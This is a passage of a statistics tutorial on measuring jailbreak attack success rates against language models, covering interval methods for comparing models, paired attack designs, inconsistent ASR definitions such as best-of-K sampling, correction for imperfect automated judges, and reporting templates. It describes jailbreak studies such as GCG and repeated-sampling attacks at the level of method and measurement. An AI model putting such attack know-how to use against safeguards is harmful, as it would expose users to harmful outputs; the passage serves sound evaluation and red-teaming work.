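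The ratio is even less certain because it divides by $\theta_B$, which the team estimated from a single success. Under the posterior, $\theta_B$ could easily be 2% or 15%. The probability that the difference or ratio exceeds a given size is often more useful to a decision-maker than the interval. Here there is an 87% chance that the difference exceeds ten percentage points, a 60% chance that it exceeds 20, and an 82% chance that A's rate is at least double B's.

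### Newcombe's interval

Newcombe's 1998 interval for a difference is a good frequentist counterpart. It combines the Wilson limits for the two models, which are 14.5% to 51.9% for A and 0.9% to 23.6% for B. Write l and u for a model's lower and upper limits. The interval for the difference runs from

$$(\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B)-\sqrt{(\hat\theta_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat\theta_B)^2}$$

to

$$(\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B)+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat\theta_A)^2+(\hat\theta_B-l_B)^2}.$$

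The lower limit for the difference uses A's lower limit and B's upper limit because the difference is smaller when A's true rate is below its observed rate and B's is above its own. The interval is 0.8 to 47.3 percentage points, close to the credible interval.

The two Wilson intervals overlap between 14.5% and 23.6%, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. Both results can hold because the rates would be equal only if both estimates were badly wrong in opposite directions. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is therefore too strict a test for a difference.

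Bowyer and colleagues accept that this interval is better than the normal approximation but consider it harder to implement because standard software libraries lack it. The calculation fits in a few spreadsheet cells, though. Newcombe's interval and Fisher's test lead to different conclusions about whether this result is significant at the 5% level, even though both are frequentist, so a team that will act on the answer should choose its method before the test.

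### A prior that expects similar models

Separate flat priors assume that knowing one model's rate doesn't help you estimate the other's. Howard illustrates the problem using infected cattle in England and Scotland. Anyone told that 80% of English cows have a virus would expect a high rate in Scotland too, but with independent flat priors, the probability that the Scottish rate is below 80% is still 80%. The rates for two versions of one chatbot are probably at least as closely related as the infection rates in the two countries.

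Howard's remedy is to multiply the separate priors by a factor that favours similar rates:

$$\exp\left[-\frac{(\varphi_A-\varphi_B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],\qquad \varphi=\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

A smaller σ means a stronger expectation that the models are alike. In the example, with flat priors and σ = 1, numerical integration gives a 94% probability that A is more vulnerable, down from 97.8%. The mean difference shrinks from 22.7 points to 14.0, because A's estimated rate falls from 32% to 27% and B's rises from 9% to 13%. With σ = 0.5, the probability falls to 85%.

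For comparing two rates, Howard concludes that "the conservative thing to do is to choose an informative prior", contrary to the usual advice that vague priors are the cautious choice. In Howard's examples, σ usually mattered much more than the choice between flat, Jeffreys and Haldane priors. The choice of prior matters less with more data. For 30 successes in 100 against 20 in 100, the posterior probability of the less likely direction is 5.2% with separate flat priors and 5.9% with the dependent prior that Howard recommends as a standard.

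A developer with several past pairs of model versions could estimate σ from how much the rates differed within each pair. A prior that makes it harder to claim an improvement also delays the discovery that a new version is worse, so it is not always the safer choice.

### When both models face the same attacks

So far the two sets of attempts have been independent. If the team instead runs the same 20 attacks once on each model, the results come in pairs. A hard attack is likely to fail on both models, so the totals of six and one no longer contain all the information.

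If B's single success came from an attack that also worked on A, then five attacks worked only on A and none worked only on B. If it came from a different attack, six worked only on A and one only on B. Attacks with the same result on both models don't indicate which is more vulnerable, so the analyst looks only at attacks that worked on one model and not the other. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be equally likely to have worked on A or on B.

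| | Only A broken: 5, only B: 0 | Only A broken: 6, only B: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided exact p-value (McNemar's test) | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Posterior probability that A is more vulnerable | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard error of the difference | 9.7 points | 12.0 points |

The posterior probabilities use a flat prior on the share of one-sided attacks that favour A. Treating the totals as independent samples gives a standard error of 11.3 points in both cases. Pairing reduces the uncertainty in the first case, where the results are positively correlated, and increases it in the second, where they are slightly negatively correlated. Positive correlation is more common, so running the same attacks on both models is usually the better design, provided the team keeps the result of every attack and not just the totals.

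Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, used this design on a much larger scale. They tested 34 language models with the same 210 attacks, which volunteers had written in a hacking game built around ten simulated AI agents. Each agent had three levels of defence, and the researchers ran its 21 attacks five times at each level. They published a 95% bootstrap interval for every model's average score.

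The researchers' bootstrap resampled only the five repetitions of each attack, so the intervals apply to these 210 attacks and not to new ones. They had also selected the attacks for their average success against seven models, which could make those seven look weaker than models not used in the selection. They found that the ranking was robust to changes in the selection, although attack quality mattered most.

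### Many models or many attack types

A ranking of 34 models contains 561 pairs. If all 34 were equally vulnerable and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false finding, the team should expect about 28 false findings. Comparing two models on ten attack types creates the same problem on a smaller scale, since the chance of at least one false finding in ten independent comparisons is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%.

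The gap between A and B in the opening example is weaker evidence of a real difference if they are the extremes of a larger group. For two models that both have a θ of 17.5%, the chance that one has at least six successes in 20 and the other at most one is 2.7%. If a team tests ten such models and reports only the worst and the best, the chance that the reported pair shows this pattern is 49%, even though all ten have the same θ.

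The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For ten attack types with 20 attempts per model on each, the p-value must be below 0.5%. Fisher's test gives a p-value that low for eight successes against none, but not for seven. With a threshold this strict, the test will miss many real differences.

A Bayesian analysis with separate flat priors gives no protection here, because the 97.8% is the same whether the team compared two models or 50. The protection has to come from the prior. A hierarchical model, like the one described earlier for prompts, uses the results from all the tested models to estimate how much their rates differ. If most rates are similar, it pulls the extreme ones towards the average. With only a few models, there is little data for that estimate, and the team may do better to rerun the suspicious pair with fresh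 attempts and count only the new results.

### Comparing the same quantity

All these methods require the two counts to estimate the same kind of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published ASR comparisons often fail this requirement. They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The quantities being estimated must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and the ASRs must be valid measurements of those quantities. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, where the new drug could look better even if it helped no one.

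Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities:

| Definition | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Harmful requests that succeed on a single attempt |
| Top-1 of K, or ASR@K | Requests that succeed at least once in K attempts |
| Top-1 over a set of rewrites | Requests that succeed with at least one of several rewritten prompts |
| Best single rewrite | Requests that succeed under whichever one rewrite works best overall |

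Even these names are unreliable, since some papers use "Top-1" for the last definition. A rate measured on the requests that the attacker used to develop the attack will also tend to be higher than one measured on new requests.

The published comparison of Generation Exploitation (0.89) with GCG (0.31), mentioned in the background section, mixed two of these definitions. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request, eight from each of 49 settings. GCG spent 500 steps improving a string of characters to append to the request, but the experimenters tested only the final string. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would be fairer to count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from those 500 steps worked.

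Repeated sampling changes the measured quantity from a one-shot rate to ASR@N, and no interval can correct for that. If both published rates came from 100 requests, Newcombe's interval for the difference would be 46 to 67 points, and the posterior probability that the first rate is higher would be practically 100%. Both results would be correct for the two rates as defined, but neither would show which attack is better. In the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues described earlier, single attempts under the same 49 settings succeeded about 20% of the time, below GCG's 31%. The ranking might therefore reverse on a one-shot basis, although GCG needs far more computation to prepare each attempt.

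Their second example is a study of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. The study made about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak, but only one with the unmodified request, as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests and the baseline on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage may come from the extra attempts, and many of the other methods scored below 60%. They recommend requiring any new attack scored by its best of K attempts to beat K repetitions of the unmodified request.

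Two rates with the same definition can still fail the second condition if the prompts or the judge are poor. The researchers read the ten requests in the same study's "political activities" category and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might in seven, and would not in two. They also cite an experiment in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, an attack had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. An analyst can correct for judge errors, but only after measuring them separately for each model.

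Using the same procedure on both models doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trained the newer model on the test prompts, its lower ASR may be specific to those prompts. Comparisons between kinds of harm can also mislead, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may mean only that the adult prompts were easier.

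Chouldechova and colleagues advise teams to define the target quantity before testing, check that complying with each prompt would be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy for each model and attack. Without detailed records, a team can fix few of these problems after testing. An analyst who has every response from a test of 392 attempts per request can recompute a one-shot rate, but can't recover the other 391 attempts from a test that made only one.

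## Three flagged answers in 50: allowing for an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge labels the answers from 50 independent attempts and flags three as successes. The flagged rate is 6%, but some flags may be wrong, and the judge may have missed real successes among the other 47. If the judge flags 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and clears 96% of real failures (its specificity), correcting for both kinds of error lowers the estimate from 6% to about 2.3%.

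In the earlier sections, θ included the judge's mistakes. Here, θ is the probability that an attempt really succeeds, which in practice means that a careful human labeller would call it a success.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The judge flags an answer either because it is a real success and the judge recognises it, or because it is a failure and the judge raises a false alarm. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the flagged rate is

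$$f=\theta\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-\theta)(1-\mathrm{Sp}).$$

With the example's figures, f = 0.04 + 0.86θ. Solving the general formula for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}=\frac{0.06-0.04}{0.86}=2.3\%.$$

At that rate, the team should expect about one correct flag and two false alarms in 50 answers. False alarms outnumber correct flags because nearly all the answers come from failed attacks.

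The estimate depends heavily on specificity. With a specificity of 98%, the estimate would be 4.5%. At 94% it would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce the 6% flagged rate, and at 92% it would be negative. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%.

The correction can also raise the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the flagged rate overestimates θ when θ is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and underestimates it when θ is above that threshold, which is 29% for this judge.

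### A joint posterior for θ and the judge's errors

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers labelled by both a human and the judge. Suppose the set has ten real successes, of which the judge flagged nine, and 50 real failures, of which it cleared 48. Flat priors then give Beta(10, 2) for sensitivity and Beta(49, 3) for specificity. The joint posterior is

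$$p(\theta,\mathrm{Se},\mathrm{Sp}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\;p(\mathrm{Se}\mid\text{calibration})\;p(\mathrm{Sp}\mid\text{calibration})\;f^{3}(1-f)^{47}.$$

The posterior for θ is no longer a simple Beta because f is a sum. Expanding $f^3(1-f)^{47}$ gives many terms with different powers of θ, one for each combination of correct flags and missed successes. If the 50 answers contained t real successes, a flat prior would give Beta(1 + t, 51 − t). The analyst doesn't know t, so the posterior is a weighted average of these Betas over the possible values of t. In this example, there is a 23% probability that all three flags are false alarms and a 20% probability that all three are correct.

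Sampling is the easiest way to compute it:

1. Draw θ from its prior, and sensitivity and specificity from their calibration posteriors.
2. Calculate f and give the draw the weight $f^3(1-f)^{47}$.
3. Repeat many times, and take weighted averages and quantiles of θ.

The analyst can instead use a grid, evaluating the joint posterior at evenly spaced values of all three quantities and adding up the results for each θ. Both methods keep θ between 0 and 1, which the Rogan-Gladen formula does not guarantee.

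| Analysis, with a flat prior on θ | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every flag as a real success | 7.7% | 2.2% to 16.2% |
| Sensitivity 90% and specificity 96%, known exactly | 5.2% | 0.3% to 14.7% |
| Sensitivity and specificity estimated from the 60 labelled answers | 6.0% | 0.3% to 17.5% |

The second row's posterior peaks at the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 2.3%, well below its mean. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that also accounts for the calibration uncertainty. For these counts, it runs from 0% to about 17%.

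Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, gave an early Bayesian treatment of errors made by software that scores translations and chatbot replies. They used the same Beta posteriors for sensitivity and specificity, and computed the posterior for θ numerically because they knew of no closed form. The weighted average above is exact, but it has 192 terms for 50 answers and would have millions for the thousands of ratings in their studies. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses a hierarchical model that also puts flat priors on sensitivity and specificity, with a separate pair for each judge.

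### Small calibration sets

After the judge clears 48 of 50 known failures, there is still a 40% posterior probability that its specificity is below 94%, the value at which the corrected estimate reaches zero. More judged answers can't remove this uncertainty. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use shows why:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

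Here n is the number of judged answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. Raising n from 50 to 5,000 lowers the standard error from 5.0 percentage points to 3.2, which is still larger than the estimate. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of answers and flagged exactly 6%, the credible interval would run from about 0.2% to 7%.

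To bring the standard error down to one point, the team would need about 500 labelled failures as well as a very large test. At low θ, the sensitivity term is tiny, so most of the labelling should go to failures. The formula's best split here is about 27 failures for every success. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first and using its error rates to choose the split.

A very poor judge makes the problem worse. In one translation example, von Däniken and colleagues had 527 labelled translations to calibrate a metric that was only about 52% accurate. They calculated that even a billion automatic ratings would add almost nothing.

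The calibration set in this example is bigger than the 50-answer test, so the team would do better to label all 50 answers by hand and use the ordinary Beta-Binomial update. A judge is useful when there are too many answers to read.

Calibration uncertainty also affects pass-or-fail decisions. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting that limit into a flagged rate and subtracting a margin for sampling and calibration error. A 10% limit on θ becomes a flagged rate of 12.6% for the example's judge. With 50 answers, the model passes with at most two flags if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, but with at most one if it estimates them from the 60-answer calibration set. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for a sample this small. Even with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels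 in their simulations, uncertainty about the judge made it noticeably harder for safe models to pass.

### Measured error rates on jailbreak data

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to GCG attacks on two Llama models. A human labelled 48 of the responses as successes. The paper's counts of missed successes and false alarms give the following rates for six of the judges.

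| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 94% | 98.0% | 65 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 97.3% | 68 |
| GPT-4o, yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 81% | 99.2% | 47 |
| GPT-4o, harm score without stated criteria | 67% | 98.4% | 48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99.4% | 33 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95.5% | 58 |

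GPT-4o without criteria flagged exactly 48 responses, the true number of successes, but 16 of its flags were wrong and it missed 16 real successes. These errors cancelled out only because the true rate happened to be at the crossover point, so the count would be wrong for a model with a different θ. The human labels came from one researcher, so they are a reference point and not the final truth about harm.

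*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. A dedicated classifier had a sensitivity of 97%. Three general language models had sensitivities from 6% to 65%, although 81% to 94% of their flags were correct.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting the ASR for it. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision removes false alarms but does nothing about missed successes. The full relation is

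$$\theta=\frac{f\times\text{precision}}{\mathrm{Se}}.$$

For the judge with 6% sensitivity, there were at least 13 times as many real successes as flags, so correcting for precision alone would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Precision also depends on θ, so a team can't use a precision figure from a vulnerable model for a robust one. The opening example's judge has a precision of 35% when θ is 2.3% and 96% when θ is 50%.

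*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects published ASRs for the judge's precision, using more than 6,600 human labels. The researchers labelled only responses that an automatic judge had flagged, so their data can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge missed. By their counts, 1,437 of the responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Such low precision is plausible because some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm. With 96% specificity and 50 attempts per request, the judge would flag at least one answer for 87% of requests even if none of the answers were harmful. ASR@N therefore needs a much more specific judge than a rate over single attempts does.

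### Missed successes and clean results

If the judge flags none of the 50 answers, the one-sided 95% upper bound from the earlier section on clean results is 5.7%, assuming a perfect judge. If the judge can miss successes but never raises false alarms, each attempt goes unflagged with probability 1 − θSe. The bound then applies to θSe, and dividing it by the sensitivity Se gives an approximate bound on θ. This is 7.5% at 76% sensitivity and 11.4% at 50%. At 6% sensitivity, this approximation fails because θ can't exceed 1. The exact posterior bound is 77%, so the clean result barely constrains θ.

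In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automatic judge against 600 human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts. They call a jailbreak universal if the judge flags success on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. With those error rates, a flagged rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%, so their test is much stricter on attackers than it seems.

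In biology, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would be flagged on only about two thirds of requests and would usually fail the test. Expert-designed jailbreaks did pass in biology against one model, Grok 4.3, so the miss rate must vary between jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks.

The true miss rate could be higher than 23.6%, because 400 of the 600 labelled answers came from a sample balanced between flagged and cleared answers. An illustrative sample might contain 100 flagged answers, 96 of them real successes, and 100 cleared answers, 28 of them real successes. The judge caught 96 of these 124 successes, a sensitivity of 77%. But if it flags only 10% of all attempts, the cleared group is nine times as large as the flagged one, and the true sensitivity is 28%. A team that samples this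 way should weight each group by its share of all attempts before calculating error rates.

### Reusing a calibration set, and prediction-powered inference

Successful attacks are rare on a robust model, so a team may want to calibrate its judge on a weaker one. This works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier detected 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. It flagged 4.4% of Llama 2 responses and 1.9% of Llama 3 responses. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with error rates pooled over both models gives 6.9% and 2.4%. The human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction widens a gap that was already in the wrong direction.

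Equal accuracy isn't enough to make flagged rates comparable either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the flagged rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem using the denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, which is known as Youden's J. A judge that flags at random has a J of zero. The correction divides any mismatch between the calibration set and the tested model by J, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch. In one simulation, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying one correction to both gave worse estimates of the difference between them than the raw flagged rates did. On real biology exam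 questions, the shared correction favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model, with intervals, before sharing a calibration set between them.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The team hand-labels a random sample of the tested model's answers, runs the judge on both that sample and a larger unlabelled one, and uses the judge only to adjust the human result. The PPI++ version is

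$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\hat f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\hat f_{\text{labelled}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the share of real successes in the labelled sample and λ controls how much the judge counts. Suppose humans find three successes in 100 answers, and the judge flags seven of those 100 and 60 of another 1,000. With λ = 1 the estimate is 3% + (6% − 7%) = 2%, and with λ = 0 it is the human result of 3%.

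The method sets λ to minimise the variance. With many unlabelled answers, the best value is the share of real successes among flagged answers minus the share among cleared ones. For the judge in the opening example this is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 2.7%. Using the judge then reduces the variance by about 30%, so 100 hand labels give about the same precision as 140 without the judge. The reduction is modest because, at such a low θ, most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

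Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels, and PPI++ was more stable in Fiedler's own simulations. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because PPI can be biased when the labelled answers come from a different population. For example, if θ is 30% in the labelled sample and 2% in the tested model, PPI with λ = 1 and the opening example's judge gives 5.9% on average, while Rogan-Gladen gives 2%, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both populations. The HarmBench classifier's results on the two Llama models show how easily those rates can differ, so a team that can label a random sample from the tested model should prefer PPI++.

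Repeated verdicts from the judge are a poor substitute for human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated judges' error rates from repeated verdicts alone. A binomial model, which treats repeated verdicts on an answer as independent, underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. A Beta-Binomial model, which allows for a judge repeating the same mistake, reduced the typical estimation error to 13 points, which is still far too large for correcting a flagged rate of 6%.

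## Reporting the posterior beside a frequentist interval

Readers need more than a count, such as two successes in 20 attempts, to interpret a result, but published work often omits even basic information. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 AI benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses in other fields, of which 56% left out the numbers that define the prior and 88% didn't check whether a different prior would change the result.

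### A template, filled in for two successes in 20

The details in this example are illustrative.

| Item | Entry | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2 successes in 20 attempts | Anyone can recompute the intervals or try another prior |
| Unit of analysis | One attempt; each request tried once | A rate over requests rises with the number of tries |
| Attack and attempt budget | One jailbreak prompt, written before the test; no retries | A stronger attack or more tries would give a different rate |
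| Choice of prompts | 20 requests drawn at random from a file of 400 requests for phishing help | Hand-picked prompts may be unusually easy or hard |
| Stopping rule | 20 attempts, fixed in advance | The confidence interval depends on it |
| Judge and error rates | One engineer labelled all 20 responses; a second disagreed on none | Labelling errors can outnumber real successes |
| Prior | Beta(1, 1), so that the main result doesn't rely on the developer's earlier tests | In a small test, the prior can decide the answer |
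| Posterior | Median 12.5%; equal-tailed 95% credible interval 3.0% to 30.4% | It gives the plausible rates under that prior |
| Frequentist interval | 95% Wilson interval, 2.8% to 30.1% | It uses no prior |
| Verdict under two priors | Probability that θ is below the 10% release limit: 35%, or 76% with the developer's Beta(1, 19); required: 95% | It shows whether the decision depends on the prior |
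| Population | This model version at default settings, this attack, the 400 requests | The result may not hold for anything else |

The written version can be short:

> The attack succeeded in two of 20 attempts (ASR over attempts 10%). Each attempt used a different request, drawn at random from 400 requests for phishing help. We fixed the number of attempts in advance, and two engineers agreed on every label. With a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior median of θ is 12.5% and the equal-tailed 95% credible interval is 3.0% to 30.4%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 2.8% to 30.1%. The probability that θ is below our 10% release limit is 35% with the flat prior and 76% with the developer's Beta(1, 19) prior. Both are below the required 95%. These results apply only to this model version, attack and set of requests.

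### Published guidance behind the template

The rows for the prior, posterior and verdict follow Kruschke's checklist, which divides a Bayesian analysis into six steps. Kruschke asks for the prior's formula and justification, the type of credible interval, the criteria for any decision, and whether the decision changes under other priors. Several checks concern simulation and don't apply here because the Beta posterior is exact. The EQUATOR Network lists the checklist, under the title *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, in its library of reporting guidelines for health research. *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* (2021) also cover the planning stage.

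A report should state which summary of the posterior it uses, because small samples give skewed distributions whose mean, median and mode differ. For Beta(3, 19), the mean is 13.6%, the median is 12.5% and the mode is 10%. Kruschke pairs the median with an equal-tailed interval and the mode with a highest-density interval. A report that makes predictions should also give the mean.

Kruschke assumes that the analyst reports all the relevant data and leaves study design out of the guidelines, so a red team needs another source for the rows on the attack, prompts and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining a threat model with three parts: what counts as a success, which harmful requests are of interest, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. The team must also state how it combines single results into a rate. Even a complete and precise description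 can define a worthless measurement. In their example, a team could define unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

If the judge is a program, the report should give its sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them, rather than a single agreement score. When 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that marks every response as safe agrees with a human 98% of the time but misses every successful attack. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Human labels need checking as well. If two engineers agree on all 20 labels, their disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%, based on the upper bound for a clean result.

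The right interval width depends on the population. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this in its publication AI 800-3. NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. In the template, the intervals are about right for the 400 requests and too wide for the 20 tested alone.

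NIST also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty. These models often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. A companion draft, AI 800-2, covers practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

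### Three faulty reports of the same data

The statement "The model's vulnerability rate is 10%" presents the observed ASR as θ and omits the number of attempts. An ASR of 10% could also come from 200 successes in 2,000 attempts, for which the Wilson interval would be 8.8% to 11.4%. A corrected version is "Two of 20 attempts succeeded (ASR over attempts 10%; 95% Wilson confidence interval for θ, 2.8% to 30.1%)."

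In the sentence "The ASR was 10% (95% CI 2.1% to 28.4%)", "CI" can mean a confidence interval or a credible interval, and the method isn't identified. These limits come from the Jeffreys prior, so the full label would be "95% equal-tailed credible interval for θ, 2.1% to 28.4%, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior". Without the full label, a developer could also try several methods and publish the interval with the lowest upper limit.

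Software can add to this confusion. Arawjo's evalstats package chooses a method automatically. For simplicity, Arawjo calls all the ranges confidence intervals, but acknowledges that some are credible intervals. An analyst who copies the package's output should look up which method it used. The package reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. This is a reasonable safeguard for automatic software, but a team with ten attempts should still report an interval, because the rate alone would be more misleading.

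The sentence "There is a 95% probability that θ is between 2.8% and 30.1%" treats a Wilson confidence interval as a probability statement about θ. To correct this, the writer can either keep the interval and call it a 95% Wilson confidence interval, or keep the probability statement and change the interval: "With a flat prior, there is a 95% probability that θ is between 3.0% and 30.4%."

This correction barely changes the numbers, but it matters because the probability that θ is inside the Wilson interval depends on the prior. That probability is about 95% with the flat prior and 91% with Beta(1, 19), because the second prior gives more weight to rates below 2.8%.

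### Reading the two intervals together

The flat-prior and Wilson intervals differ by less than half a percentage point at each end. This is expected because both use the same 20 results and the same binomial model, and the flat prior adds little information. Their agreement helps check the arithmetic but does not independently confirm the result.

Any mistake in the binomial model also affects both methods. Suppose the 20 attempts were really four attempts on each of five requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same request. They would then carry about as much information as eight independent attempts, and the Wilson interval would be 1.5% to 44%. The two reported intervals would still agree closely, but both would be much too narrow.

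When the intervals differ noticeably, the likely causes are the prior, the stopping rule and the conservatism of an exact method. All rows below use two successes in 20 attempts.

| Credible interval | Confidence interval | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior: 3.0% to 30.4% | Wilson: 2.8% to 30.1% | Negligible difference |
| Flat prior: 3.0% to 30.4% | Clopper-Pearson: 1.2% to 31.7% | Conservatism of the exact method |
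| Beta(1, 19) prior: 1.6% to 17.3% | Wilson: 2.8% to 30.1% | Prior |
| Flat prior: 3.0% to 30.4% | Exact interval for a test that stops at the second success: 1.2% to 26.0% | Stopping rule |

The analyst can find out why the two intervals differ by changing one choice at a time. If switching to a flat prior removes most of the difference, the prior caused it. If the difference appears with Clopper-Pearson but not with Wilson, it comes from Clopper-Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage. A difference caused by the stopping rule doesn't mean either calculation is wrong.

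A strong prior can be harder to notice when it matches the data. Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10%, the same as the observed ASR, and gives a credible interval of 2.9% to 20.9%. The lower limit is almost the same as Wilson's, but the upper limit is nine percentage points lower because the prior counts as 20 extra attempts. The credible interval is the better summary if those attempts represent a relevant earlier test, but readers should rely on the Wilson interval if nobody can justify them.

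### Choosing a limit and sample size before a release decision

A release decision usually depends on whether θ is below some limit, so the lower end of a two-sided interval hardly matters. A one-sided upper bound is more useful when readers have different limits, because each can compare it with their own limit. For the template's data, the 95% upper bound is 27.1% with a flat prior.

If the team has already set a limit, the probability that θ exceeds it is more informative than a 95% upper bound. With a flat prior, this probability is 65% for a limit of 10%, 18% for 20% and 3% for 30%. Under the same prior, both lead to the same decision, because the bound is below the limit exactly when the probability that θ exceeds the limit is less than 5%.

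The team should base the limit on how much harm it can tolerate. For example, an operator who expects 1,000 attempts a month and can contain 50 successful ones would set a limit of 5%. If attackers can retry, the limit should apply to ASR@N instead.

The required probability depends on how bad each mistake would be, as in Kaur's regulator example. The usual 95% standard suits a team that considers a bad release 19 times as harmful as a needless delay. Kruschke advises explaining any such losses in the report and setting decision limits before seeing the results.

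The team can then choose how many attempts to make and how many successes to allow. In each test below, a model passes only if its one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is below 10%.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if θ is 10% | If θ is 5% | If θ is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 41% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 60% |
| 89 | 4 | 5.0% | 54% | 87% |
| 167 | 10 | 4.8% | 78% | 99% |

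All four tests reject a model with a θ of 10% about equally often, but the smaller ones also reject many acceptable models. The smallest test rejects 59% of models with a θ of 3%, so it makes sense only if the team expects θ to be far below the limit or is willing to delay good models.

The 20-attempt test in the template was too small to meet its own standard. Even with no successes, the flat prior would have given only an 89% probability that θ was below 10%. The team should have done this one-minute calculation before the test.

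The sample size also depends on how the team states its standard. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5% and calculates that 138 clean attempts halve the odds in favor of the higher rate, while 458 cut them to a tenth of their starting value.

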